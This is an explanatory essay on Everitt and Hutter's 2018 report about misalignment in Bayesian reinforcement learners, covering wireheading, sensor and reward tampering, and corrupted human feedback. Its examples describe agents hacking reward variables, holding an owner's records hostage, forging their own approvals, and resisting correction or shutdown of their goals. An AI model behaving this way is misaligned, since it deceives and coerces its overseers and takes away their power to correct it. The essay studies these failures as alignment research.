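# Everitt and Hutter's report on the alignment problem for Bayesian history-based reinforcement learners

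## What does the report ask, and how does it define misalignment?

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* is a 2018 technical report by Tom Everitt, then at DeepMind and the Australian National University, and Marcus Hutter of the same university. Everitt and Hutter ask how the goal of a very capable AI system that learns to collect reward can differ from its designer's goal, and which design changes would remove each cause of the difference. They consider three sources of reward: a program fixed in advance, a human who gives reward directly, and a program that keeps learning from human data.

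Everitt and Hutter's report won the $5,000 first prize in the second round of the AI Alignment Prize before it reached its final form. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev (2018) ran the prize with money from the researcher Paul Christiano and received 37 entries for that round. A public draft of 27 April 2018 has a slightly different title, *The Alignment Problem for History-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learners*, and a bolder abstract, in which the proposed tools together yield "a number of aligned AI designs". The revision of 22 June replaces these with "high-level blueprints". A note on the revision's first page now refers readers to the paper on reward tampering that superseded it.

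### Why alignment is hard

Everitt and Hutter start from two difficulties, the first of which is that human values are specific. Most people prefer a future full of happy beings to an empty one, but most would find a future in which a single happy experience repeats until the end of the universe repulsive, because it lacks variety and growth. This example comes from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody has a full list of what a good future must contain, and a powerful system that works from an incomplete list may follow it too literally, like a genie granting a wish.

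The other difficulty is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A reward is a measure used as a target. It may track good performance until a capable agent finds a way to increase the reward without performing well, in the extreme case by taking control of the reward signal itself.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, put the two difficulties into one mathematical model. Before release, their agent passes a test that allows its values to differ from human values in at most a set fraction of world states. In one example the agent controls two railway switches, giving four possible states. Humans value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a collision, at 0. An agent that agrees on the first three but values the collision at 1 is wrong about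 only a quarter of the states, yet it will aim for the collision. Cross and colleagues prove that if humans regard no state as perfect, only a test that requires agreement on every state rules out such an agent. The theorem does not establish how likely training is to produce one.

An imperfect measure can remain useful even under strong optimisation. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results in which the outcome depends on how often extreme values occur. If the true goal takes extreme values more often than the measurement error does, optimising the measure continues to help. As extreme errors become more common, optimisation first stops helping and then does harm.

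### Bayesian agents and AIXI

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly takes an action and receives a percept from its environment. A percept contains an observation, such as a camera image, and usually a reward, which in this report is a number between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Everitt and Hutter's agents see only percepts, not the complete state of the world that many textbook agents see at every step. The title describes them as history-based because they use the whole history of past actions and percepts to choose each action. A policy is the rule that turns a history into the next action.

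Such an agent does not know which environment it is in. A Bayesian agent keeps a list of candidate environments, gives each a weight, and shifts weight towards the candidates that predict its percepts well. Suppose it starts with two equally weighted candidates, one in which a lever always pays out and one in which it pays out half the time. After two payouts in a row, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the agent assigns probability 0.9 to a third. The weighted combination of candidates is called a Bayesian mixture.

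AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, is the extreme case, in which the list contains every computable environment. Leike (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, gives the starting weight of an environment as 2 to the power −K, where K is the length of its shortest description, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI then follows the policy with the highest expected reward under the mixture, though no computer can run AIXI exactly.

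The 2018 framework makes fewer assumptions than AIXI. It allows any countable list of environments, does not require the true one to be on the list, and lets the agent maximise any well-behaved function of its history, such as the sum of its rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) later set out to extend AIXI to general utility functions, partly to help with alignment.

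Everitt and Hutter study ideal Bayesian agents, which nobody can build, because Bayesian theory gives a consistent account of learning. They also argue that an intelligent agent has reason to become more nearly Bayesian, so capable systems may converge on the ideal. They draw a loose parallel with neural networks, in which the effectively different settings of a network resemble a list of hypotheses and its tendency to favour some settings resembles a prior. However, they note that real networks update imperfectly and warn against reading too much into the parallel. The framework's practical relevance depends on the convergence argument, which is a prediction about future systems.

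### Putting the agent inside its environment

The standard model assumes that the environment can affect the agent only through percepts, although a real machine runs on hardware that its own actions can affect. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls the original AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because of this assumption, and cites the usual comparison with a video game player, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him.

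Everitt and Hutter therefore include the agent's policy at each time step in their model of the world. A "corruption function", which depends on the current state and action, turns the current policy into the next one. Usually it leaves the policy unchanged, but some actions in some states may rewrite it. They model changes to the reward function and other parts of the agent in the same way. Corruption here means any unintended change to a part of the system, whether or not the agent aims at it.

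They draw these influences as causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. In their introductory example, a burglar or a small earthquake can set off a burglar alarm, which causes the security company to call. Suppose a burglar comes on one night in a hundred and always triggers the alarm, and an earthquake triggers it on one in a hundred of the other nights. Someone who hears the alarm should put the chance of a burglar at about one half. If they instead switch the alarm on by hand, the company still calls, but they learn nothing about burglars, so the chance stays at one in a hundred.

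The do-operator, which Everitt and Hutter take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, expresses the second situation. To compute the effect of do(alarm = on), one deletes the arrows into the alarm, fixes it at "on", and leaves everything else as it was. Similarly, do(π₁ = π) gives an agent the policy π at the start and then lets events run, including events that alter the policy, while do(π₁:∞ = π) holds the policy fixed for ever. The definition of misalignment uses do(π₁ = π), which allows the policy to change.

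This way of evaluating a policy treats it as an intervention from outside. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a more fully embedded agent, which predicts its own actions as well as its percepts and treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. The 2018 agents can foresee damage to themselves but do not reason this way.

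### The definition and what it guarantees

Let U(h) be the agent's utility for a complete history h of actions and percepts. The designer's true utility function is about the course of the world, including parts that the agent never observes, so the two functions need a common footing. Everitt and Hutter write a translated version, here T(h): the average true utility of the ways the world may have gone, given the history h. Definition 1 then reads:

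misalignment = E[ |T − U| ], given do(π₁ = π)

In words, it is the expected gap between the two utilities over the histories that the agent's actual behaviour brings about in the true environment, which the report labels μ. Two further quantities use the same histories. True value is the expected true utility, a measure of how much good the agent does its designer. μ-intelligence is the expected agent utility, a measure of how well the agent achieves its own goal in the environment it really inhabits. Proposition 4 connects them:

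true value ≥ μ-intelligence − misalignment

The proof uses the law of total expectation, by which averaging T over histories gives the same result as averaging the true utility over the world. True value and μ-intelligence are therefore averages of T and U under the same distribution, so they cannot differ by more than the average absolute difference between T and U. The same reasoning shows that true value is at most μ-intelligence plus misalignment.

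Two small cases show how tight the floor can be. In each, the agent's policy leads to two equally likely histories.

| Agent's utilities | True utilities | μ-intelligence | Misalignment | Floor on true value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In the upper row, the lower bound is met exactly. In the lower row, the agent achieves nothing by its own standard but does its designer as much good as the upper bound allows. Everitt and Hutter thought most AI systems of 2018 were in a similar position, with reward functions that would be poor guides under extreme optimisation but too little capability to optimise that hard. They expected the value of a highly intelligent agent to fall rapidly as misalignment grows. The proposition alone does not imply this, because it sets only a lower bound. Their expectation also requires the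 premise that a capable agent will seek out histories where U is high and T is low.

### Does the number measure what it should?

A utility function has no natural scale, so Everitt and Hutter shift and stretch both functions until each has an average of 0 and an average square of 1. Their formula doesn't specify a policy, although the averages depend on how the agent acts. If the averages are taken under the agent's own policy, every agent has a μ-intelligence and a true value of 0 by construction, and the proposition becomes trivial. This normalization works only with a fixed reference mix of policies, and the amount of misalignment then depends on the mix. The upper row of the table fits a reference mix of four equally weighted histories, with agent utilities 1, 1, −1, −1 and true utilities 1, −1, 1, −1, where the agent's policy reaches the first two. The inequality holds with or without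 the normalization.

A reader who posted notes under the prize announcement raised a different problem. A human and an AI may agree on the best policy and still count as misaligned because their utilities have different spreads. Giving both functions the same spread, as the June text does, only partly solves this. For example, three histories with equal weight in the reference mix could have true utilities of 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, and agent utilities of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Both functions satisfy the convention and rank the first history highest, but an agent that goes straight to that history still has a misalignment of 0.19.

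The same reader noted that misalignment can be zero for a policy other than the one the AI would most prefer. This seems the more serious of the two complaints. The definition covers only histories that the current policy reaches, so an agent that has not yet found a harmful shortcut can have zero misalignment. Everitt thanked the reader and promised an updated draft.

The reader suggested comparing the policies that each utility function would select. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues do something similar in *STARC* (2023) for agents that see the full state of the world. They point out that a tiny reward function and its negative are numerically close but rank all policies in opposite order. Their method first removes differences between reward functions that never affect the ranking of policies, then brings both functions to a common scale and measures the distance between them. They prove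 that this distance gives upper and lower bounds on how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong function. In the version that *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes, 0 means nearly the same ranking and 1 nearly the opposite, and almost all reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

Definition 1 has no comparable interpretation and is best understood as the term that makes Proposition 4 true. The problem with the scale doesn't affect Everitt and Hutter's later arguments about incentives, because those depend on which histories are best under a given utility function.

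### Agents that do not try to stay aligned

Everitt and Hutter define meta-misalignment as "a lack of desire for staying aligned", which an agent may have even while it shares its designer's goal. It can arise when the agent's beliefs exclude the possibility that its utility function will change. The agent then enters situations that change the function, and afterwards pursues a different goal. They regard this as worse than most accidents. A robot that breaks its own sensors typically leaves the world about as good as if the robot had never existed, whereas a capable agent with a corrupted goal may destroy what it used to value.

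One can describe the same behaviour as incompetence, since such an agent fails to protect its goal, or as indifference to the corruption of that goal.

### Questioning every node

Everitt and Hutter look for sources of misalignment by drawing a causal graph of the agent and its environment, with a node for everything the agent could influence. They then ask whether each function in the graph may have been specified wrongly, whether it can be misled, and whether the agent or anything else can modify it. For each signal or state, they ask whether it can be misleading and whether it can be modified inappropriately.

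An AI guard with the burglar alarm might earn reward for every night without a call from the security company. The rule that triggers the alarm is a function. The installer may make it too insensitive, a burglar may stay out of the sensor's view, or the guard may rewire it. The call is a signal. It may wrongly report an earthquake as a burglary, or the guard may cut the telephone line. Rewiring the alarm and cutting the line are both wireheading, which means taking control of the reward instead of doing the task.

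The procedure systematically checks only what the graph includes. If the modeller leaves out the telephone line, the procedure's questions will not reveal that the guard can cut it. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that the method also assumes that time steps, actions and observations are what the designer takes them to be, and that an agent that draws those boundaries differently may go wrong in ways the analysis misses.

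Rohin Shah praised the report in the Alignment Newsletter for how it organised earlier work, but worried that its guarantees depend heavily on how one models the situation. For example, a person who sleeps well wakes up better able to think. One could model this as "policy corruption" or as a fixed policy that takes tiredness as one of its inputs.

Where the line between agent and input is drawn affects what the agent plans for. Suppose an agent plans as though its policy could never change. It sees no benefit in resting if rest counts as a change of policy, but if tiredness is an input, it sees the benefit and plans for it. A theorem that such an agent has no incentive to alter its own policy would hold under both models, but it would apply to different physical events in each. A designer who relies on the theorem therefore has to defend the placement of the line as well as the proof, and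 the line is at least as hard to draw for a machine that retrains itself or edits its own notes as it is for an agent that sleeps.

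## What goes wrong when the reward function is fixed in advance, and what helps?

Everitt and Hutter first consider a setup in which a designer specifies the reward function before launching the agent, and nobody revises it afterwards. The designer may write the function by hand or fit it to data, such as recordings of a human doing the task. The function receives the same observations as the agent, so it has no direct access to the state of the world.

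Everitt and Hutter give four reasons why a reward function fixed in advance will differ from the designer's true utility function. People do not fully know their own preferences. They cannot put all the preferences they do know into a program, because programs have bugs, and time and computing power are limited. The program must evaluate the world using only the agent's actions and observations. The agent's actions may also affect the machinery that produces the reward, as well as the world outside it.

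### Where the chain can break

An action changes the state of the world, and the sensors turn that state into an observation. The reward function turns the observation into a number, which reaches the agent as the reward signal. The designer wants the agent to raise the number by improving the state, but the agent may be able to interfere with the sensors, the reward function or the reward signal instead. Everitt and Hutter used their node-by-node method to collect examples of interference at each link in this chain, and marked whether each example had really happened.

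| Link | Failure | Example | Status in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | The agent changes it | A system-administration agent overwrites the variable that holds its reward | Hypothetical |
| Reward function | The agent changes it | An agent that gets wireless updates writes its own update, which always returns the maximum | Hypothetical |
| Reward function | The designer got it wrong | A boat in the video game CoastRunners circles to collect points instead of racing | Real |
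| Observation | The agent tampers with its sensors | A surveillance agent rewarded for low crime blacks out its cameras | Hypothetical |
| Observation | The agent controls everything it sees | An agent builds a "delusion box" around itself | Hypothetical |
| Observation | Working sensors give a misleading picture | A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt points its sensors at a clean patch | Hypothetical |
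| Observation | The sensor has a fault | A self-driving car uses a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived | Hypothetical |

The system administrator is the most detailed case. It watches over memory and storage, blocks attacks and installs patches. Its designers chose its reward function carefully and trained it rigorously. While inspecting a suspicious process, it notices that one variable in memory matches its own reward almost perfectly, and it finds that changing the variable raises its reward far beyond the normal range. It then starts encrypting the whole system with a secret key so that neither the owners nor anything else can lower the variable again, and the owners lose their computers.

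This is wireheading in its original sense. The name comes from experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats could stimulate their brains' pleasure centres through an electrode. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, writes that the rats neglected to eat in order to keep activating the wire.

A toy version of sensor tampering had already occurred by 2018. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained two learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, on a small grid where each watered tomato plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent earns reward for the number of plants that look watered. One cell contains a bucket, and an agent that puts it over its head sees every plant as watered. Both agents learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants. The rewards alone don't distinguish this trick from an ingenious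 solution, such as a sprinkler that waters every plant at once, and Leike and colleagues ask how an agent could know the difference.

### Why a penalty for tampering fails

Writing a reward function that gives a low reward for tampering does not stop a capable agent that maximises its reward signal. Everitt and Hutter explain why with Theorem 19 in their appendix. The proof is that no reward can exceed 1, so a history with a reward of 1 at every step has the highest possible utility, whatever produced those rewards.

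The reward function computes the penalty for hacking, and the penalty reaches the agent only through the reward signal, so an agent that controls the function or the signal can remove it. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 a step for ten steps, and the reward function gives 0 on the step when the agent hacks the signal. If the hack then produces 1 on each of the other nine steps, hacking earns 9 in total and honest work earns 8, so the agent hacks despite the penalty.

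The theorem identifies the best histories but does not show that an agent will find them. A penalty may still deter an agent that is likely to be caught before it finishes the hack. Everitt and Hutter limit their conclusion to agents with a high ability to corrupt their rewards. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents software demonstrations of history-based reinforcement learners, includes one of wireheading and describes it as "almost by definition" the most rational way to maximise reward.

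An agent may choose to hack its reward without being certain that the hack is available. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described the delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before they reach it. Hibbard sets out their argument for reward maximisers. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r the average reward for honest behaviour. The expected reward for using the box is at least p, because the box gives a reward of 1 if it exists. The expected reward for leaving it alone is at most rp + (1 − p). If r is 0.8, the agent does better by using the box once p exceeds five sixths. Where a box does exist, exploration can raise p above that threshold. Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments fall short of complete proofs.

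Everitt and Hutter's earlier paper, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), uses a similar device for rewards. Each state of the world comes with a function that converts an "inner" reward into the one the agent observes. If the agent has rigged its reward sensor, the function returns 1 whatever the inner reward was.

### Scoring imagined futures with today's reward function

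Simulation optimisation changes what the agent maximises. The two utility functions, with discount factor γ, are:

standard utility = Σ γᵏ rₖ

simulation-optimising utility at time t = Σ γᵏ Rₜ(a₁o₁ … aₖoₖ)

In the standard formula, rₖ is the reward signal that the agent receives at step k. In the other formula, Rₜ is the agent's reward function at the current time t, which it applies to the actions a and observations o of an imagined future. That formula's sum includes neither future reward signals nor future versions of the reward function, so the agent can change them but gains nothing by doing so. Everitt and Hutter describe the standard agent as simulating evaluations and this one as evaluating simulations.

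For example, consider ten steps without discounting. Honest work scores 0.8 a step. Hacking the signal raises it to 1 a step, but today's reward function would give the resulting events only 0.1 a step. The standard agent maximises the signal, so it hacks for a total of 10 instead of working for 8. The simulation optimiser uses today's reward function to evaluate both options, so it chooses honest work, which totals 8, over hacking, which totals 1.

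The method removes a reason to tamper with the signal or the reward function, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to avoid tampering. If tampering changed nothing that the current reward function measures, the simulation optimiser would be indifferent to it.

It also requires an agent that can predict future observations separately from their rewards. Model-based agents such as AIXI do this. Model-free agents, which were more common in practice, learn directly from past rewards how much reward each action tends to bring. Their estimates mix prediction and evaluation. Everitt and Hutter knew of no way to separate the two and left a model-free version as an open question.

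Everitt and Hutter credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with perhaps the first use of the idea. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. It judges rewrites by its current utility function, so it has no reason to adopt a new one that rates every outcome as perfect. However, Schmidhuber's typical utility function is the expected sum of future reward inputs. A machine with that function would keep its goal of collecting reward, but it could still pursue that goal by tampering with the inputs.

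### The camera problem

Simulation optimisation leaves the observations exposed, because they remain in the formula and the agent's actions can affect them. By Theorem 20, a history can be optimal for a simulation optimiser only if today's reward function gives it a perfect score. It follows that an optimal history contains no kind of corruption that the function marks down. (The theorem takes for granted that some history can earn a perfect score.)

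The protection therefore depends on how good the reward function is. Suppose the surveillance agent's function gives a black image a score of 1 per step, because it shows no crime, while normal surveillance scores 0.8. Over ten steps, blinding the camera earns 10 and normal surveillance earns 8, so the simulation optimiser blinds the camera, just as the standard agent would.

A reward function that depends only on images gives the same reward for a quiet street and a perfect fake of one. A function that also depends on the agent's actions can penalise cutting the camera cable. This penalty works against a simulation optimiser, because the agent cannot escape it by changing the reward function later. But the designer has to anticipate the ways of fooling the sensors, and Everitt and Hutter doubt that anyone could write a function that penalises them all.

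Hibbard had proposed a way to avoid such a list. His agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and its utility depends on the state of the world according to that model. In one of his examples, the agent earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts a variable that can be on or off. The variable is predictable on three steps out of four and random on the other, so an agent that watches it earns 0.875 a step on average. The agent can also overwrite its observations, but it then loses track of the variable and earns only 0.5, so it has a reason to keep its sensors working.

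In a fully predictable world, an agent that has learned the model no longer has a reason to keep observing. The designer must also describe the goal in terms that will match something in the model the agent later learns. For example, if the goal is John Smith's good health, the agent has to identify both John Smith and health in its model. Hibbard supported the proposal with two small examples but no general proof.

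### Planning for a change of policy

A simulation optimiser always uses the reward function it has at the time. If an accident or a hacker replaces the function on Tuesday, the agent will pursue the new goal from then on. Whether it tries on Monday to prevent this depends on how it predicts its own behaviour.

Suppose an agent values only diamonds and can collect ten of them over the next ten steps. One plan would gain it an extra diamond now but change its goal, so that it would collect rocks during those steps instead. A self-corruption unaware agent predicts the future as if its present policy would continue whatever happens, so it expects to collect the ten diamonds either way. It compares 11 diamonds with 10 and accepts the plan. A self-corruption aware agent foresees that it would collect rocks, so it compares 1 diamond with 10 and rejects the plan. In do-operator notation, the unaware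 agent evaluates a policy π under do(πₜ:∞ = π) and the aware agent under do(πₜ = π).

The supporting proofs come from earlier work. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. They compare three designs:

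- A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step with whatever utility function it will have by then. Submitting the command is optimal for it.
- An "ignorant" agent scores the future with its present function but assumes that its present policy will continue. It is indifferent to the command and may submit it by accident.
- A "realistic" agent uses its present function and predicts how the command would change its play. It declines, because its future self would win fewer games.

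Hibbard had proved that an agent that changes itself only for a strict gain will keep its utility function. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition and proved that every optimal realistic agent, however it breaks ties, will turn itself only into agents that act equally well by the original utility function. The result covers the situations that the agent actually reaches and assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do. It does not rule out the agent altering the chess program to report false victories, since that changes the agent's input and not its goal.

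The 2018 report adds a distinction between the utility function and the reward function. An agent aware of self-corruption protects its utility function. A standard agent's utility function is the sum of its reward signals, so its best policy is to maximise that sum even if the reward function changes. An aware standard agent will therefore protect its drive to collect reward but still replace the reward function with a more generous one. A simulation optimiser's goal changes with its reward function, so awareness gives it a reason to protect that function. Everitt and Hutter conclude that self-corruption awareness is useful mainly in combination with simulation optimisation.

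### Protecting a goal or accepting correction

An aware agent guards its reward function against hackers and takes care not to damage it when improving itself. It will also resist its designers if they try to correct a mistake in the reward function. Everitt and colleagues noted that if the agent's goal is supposed to change as it learns, the agent also has a reason to stop that learning. Similarly, if its design makes it explore even when this lowers its expected utility, it has a reason to stop exploring.

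An unaware agent is indifferent to being corrected, but also to being hacked. It also has no reason to improve its own software or hardware, because it ignores how the improvement would change its later behaviour.

An unaware agent lets its designers correct it, but the correction does not extend to any helpers it has built. Suppose the agent builds ten robots to help with its work and gives each a copy of its reward function. If the designers then discover an error and correct the agent, the ten robots still have the old function. Everitt and Hutter say that for this reason the unaware agent falls short of full corrigibility, the technical term for cooperating with correction.

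Everitt and Hutter also observe that an unaware agent will not resist being made aware, whereas an aware agent will resist being made unaware. If an agent becomes aware by accident, the change may therefore be hard to undo, so a designer who wants a correctable agent needs external safeguards to keep it unaware.

There was little evidence about how to build either kind. Leike and colleagues tested a related weakness in a grid containing a gold coin worth 50 and a flask of whisky worth 5. An agent that drinks the whisky then moves randomly 90% of the time and struggles to reach the coin. Rainbow drank the whisky when it learned off-policy, as it normally does, meaning it estimated the value of the best policy as though it could always follow that policy. A version that learned on-policy, from the behaviour it actually produced, avoided the whisky.

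Everitt and Hutter cite this environment as evidence that on-policy agents are aware in at least some settings, but they name A2C as the agent. Leike and colleagues say that the test makes no sense for A2C, which does not use the kind of exploration that the whisky alters. The comparison between the two versions of Rainbow does support the claim, but the support is limited because the environment resets after every episode, so the agent can drink the whisky many times before it learns to avoid it. An agent cannot learn by repetition to avoid a permanent change to its goal. The 2018 report lists as an open question whether on-policy methods produce real awareness or something in between.

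### Keeping to the original channels

A very capable agent might build new sensors and limbs, then use them to act on the world and stage high-reward scenes for its original camera. Because the reward function receives only the original observations, it would reward these scenes as if they were real.

Everitt and Hutter's answer is action-observation grounding, which means that the agent searches only among policies that take its original observations as input and produce its original actions as output. The search therefore cannot select a plan that needs other inputs or outputs. Their ideal Bayesian agents have this property by definition, but whether a practical system would have it is an open question. They point to an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in which an automatic search over electronic circuits produced a radio, a sensor that nobody had planned.

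The reader who posted notes under the prize announcement objected that a grounded agent may still want the extra equipment. It could use its original arm to build a second robot with its own cameras. The robot could then show the original camera a perfect scene, with the information the agent needs hidden in the details. This plan is within the permitted set because all the information would arrive through the original camera and every command would leave through the original arm.

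The objection seems correct, because grounding limits the form of a policy, but a policy of the permitted form can still have almost any physical effect. Everitt and Hutter partly accept this. They call grounding a partial remedy and say that the agent will often have a reason to tamper with its original sensors through its original actions.

### When the reward function itself is wrong

None of the three tools helps with a reward function that was wrong from the start. The CoastRunners boat's reward function gave more points for hitting the same targets repeatedly than for finishing the race, so the boat circled without tampering with anything. A simulation optimiser with that function would score both plans and choose to circle. If it were also self-corruption aware, it would have a reason to stop the designers from repairing the function.

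More capable agents will not correct such errors on their own. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent has a reason to become less clumsy if clumsiness loses it reward, but no reason to fix a faulty reward function. Everitt and Hutter judged both misspecified reward functions and corrupted observations hard to deal with while the reward function stays fixed, and turned to designs in which people keep giving feedback after launch.

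## What changes when people supply the feedback?

In the simplest arrangement, a person watches the agent and presses a "thumbs up" or "thumbs down" button on a remote control, which sends a reward of 1 or 0. Everitt and Hutter point out that this avoids the two problems they found hardest with a fixed reward function. There is no reward program to get wrong, and the agent gains nothing by blocking its own camera, because the person judges from what they see themselves.

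Similar problems return in a different form. In Everitt and Hutter's main example, a household robot earns reward through a remote control that works only with its owner's fingerprint and sends its signal over an encrypted channel. The robot leaves the remote alone but takes the owner's vinyl records hostage, threatening to break one whenever it gets less than the maximum reward. It also breaks records if anyone comes too close or its charging outlet loses power. The owner presses "thumbs up" but regrets buying the robot.

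Everitt and Hutter also list agents that drug the supervisor, implant false memories of good deeds that still deserve a reward, or slip flattering stories into the supervisor's news feed. In one real case, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover where it only appeared to a human judge to be holding it. Theorem 21 extends the earlier result about perfect rewards to feedback from people, and it holds even if the person punishes corruption.

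Most of the earlier remedies stop working. Simulation optimisation needs a reward function that the agent can inspect, and the agent cannot inspect a person's judgement. It could try to infer the person's preferences from past rewards, but rewards that may be corrupt reveal too little. Self-corruption awareness helps only if the agent's goal is worth protecting. Action-observation grounding does not help because the person judges from their own observations.

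### Putting a program back in between

Everitt and Hutter's third arrangement adds a reward predictor, which keeps learning a reward function from human data while the agent runs. The data may be demonstrations, comparisons between two behaviours, or stories about good and bad conduct. Since the agent can inspect the predictor, it can again use simulation optimisation, so it has no reason to tamper with the predictor or the reward signal.

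The human data also offers some protection against faked observations. Suppose the agent shows its own camera a perfect scene and the predictor gives it a high reward. A person who sees the real room reports that it is a mess, and the predictor learns to give the faked scene a low reward. The agent must then do something useful or find a new deception. How well this works depends on how fast the predictor learns, and it fails completely if the agent controls the data.

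In another of their scenarios, a city called AItopia puts an AI in charge of its water, electricity, traffic and public funding. Residents use a web form to tell the AI what they want. While experimenting with a better form, the AI discovers that it can submit as many preferences as it likes. It approves all its own actions, including these approvals, and the residents' answers soon have almost no influence.

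### Direct and indirect incentives

Everitt and Hutter use "data corruption" for interference with the human data, with the person who gives it, or with what that person observes. An agent has a direct incentive to corrupt data if it prefers doing so because the misled predictor will give higher rewards. It has an indirect incentive if it prefers a data-corrupting policy for any other reason. The city AI's incentive is direct if it fills in forms to change what the predictor rewards. It would be indirect if the AI chose a new form because it was cheap to run, and the form happened to lose complaints.

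To make the distinction exact, Everitt and Hutter imagine two policies that produce different data, but whose actions and observations have the same probabilities in every environment and under every true reward function. If the agent values the two policies differently, only the data can explain it, so the incentive is direct.

An indirect incentive is mainly dangerous when the corrupted data leads the predictor to reward further corruption. Otherwise the agent will eventually return to a policy that does not corrupt the data, and people can then correct the predictor.

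### When cross-checking can expose false rewards

The type of data matters because an agent that learns only from rewards cannot tell good situations from corrupted ones. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot that gets maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its reward sensor. The robot may suspect that the shower reward is false, but the shower reward could equally be genuine and the reward for baking cakes false.

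Their proof generalises this. Take any true reward function and replace each reward r with 1 − r, then adjust the corruption so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent cannot distinguish the two worlds, and what is good in one is bad in the other. Without some limit on corruption, the worst-case loss of every policy is therefore at least half the largest possible loss. (Loss here is the true reward that an agent misses compared with one that knows its environment.)

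Limiting the number of corrupt states does not solve the problem either. Everitt and colleagues construct worlds with at most two corrupt states and many good ones where an agent that treats reward purely as evidence still settles in a bad state. If ten states could be corrupt, the agent's average loss can reach 0.9 per step out of a possible 1, which is no better than the loss of an agent that maximizes observed reward.

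Decoupled data is feedback about situations other than the one in which the agent receives it. Everitt and Hutter's smallest example has two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them produces false reports.

| Type of feedback | Report received in state 1 | Report received in state 2 | True values still possible (state 1, state 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
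| Decoupled | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any other answer would require false reports from both states. Theorem 19 of the 2017 paper extends this idea to show that, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true value of every state for which it can receive reports from either one state known to be safe or more than 2q states. With two corrupt states, for example, reports from five states are enough, because at least three are correct and agree.

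Stories meet this condition well, since a story can describe any situation and the agent can receive it almost anywhere. So do careful evaluations that people give while the agent is back in a secure laboratory. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which the agent infers a person's preferences by watching them act, is a borderline case because a person's action mostly reveals the value of states they could soon reach. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which a CIRL agent misperceives the human's actions in one state, gets no evidence about preferences anywhere else, and wrongly concludes that the human wants to stay there.

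Theorem 19 applies to a world with finitely many states, where the agent can visit and recognise every state and each state's corruption is fixed. Everitt and colleagues left open what happens when the agent's own actions influence the corruption, as they do in the city AI's case. The theorem supports cross-checking more as a defence against faulty sensors than against a scheming agent.

Everitt and Hutter accept that decoupled data may not be enough. A patient agent could tolerate low rewards for a while if supplying false data over a long period would eventually shift the predictor's outputs in its favor. Their discussion of decoupled data is also unfinished, because a sentence about how it can still fail stops halfway through.

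The reader who posted notes under the prize announcement objected that richer data does not solve the problem of induction. An agent may know everything about people's preferences in ordinary situations and have heard stories about unusual ones, yet still misjudge a situation that nobody mentioned. Theorem 19 avoids this difficulty only by assuming that the agent can collect reports about every state.

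### How an agent can plan to mislead its predictor

A simulation-optimising agent has to decide which data the predictor should use when it scores an imagined future h. Everitt and Hutter compare three choices, where RP is the predictor's score:

stationary: RP(h, given the data received so far)

dynamic: RP(h, given the data so far and the data the plan would produce)

counterfactual: average of RP(h, given the data a default policy would produce)

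The dynamic choice is natural for an agent that looks ahead, because it anticipates what the predictor will learn, but it is dangerous if the predictor is naive. Their Example 32 uses a predictor that works like a lookup table, storing pairs of histories and rewards and returning the latest reward stored for a history. The true reward is always below 1/2. An honest policy leaves the table correct, while a corrupting policy adds an entry at every step that gives the current history a reward of 1. By their formulas, honesty is worth at most 1/(2(1 − γ)) and corruption is worth 1/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.9, honesty is worth at most 5 and corruption is worth 10.

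They propose four ways to remove this direct incentive.

### Ignoring future data

An agent with a stationary reward function scores every plan with its current predictor. False data that arrives later cannot raise that score, so the agent has no direct incentive to produce it. Everitt and Hutter prove this in Theorem 26 for agents unaware of self-corruption, meaning they plan as if their policy will never change.

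The restriction to unaware agents is essential. An aware agent would resist new data as it resists other changes to its goal, possibly by incapacitating the people who supply the data.

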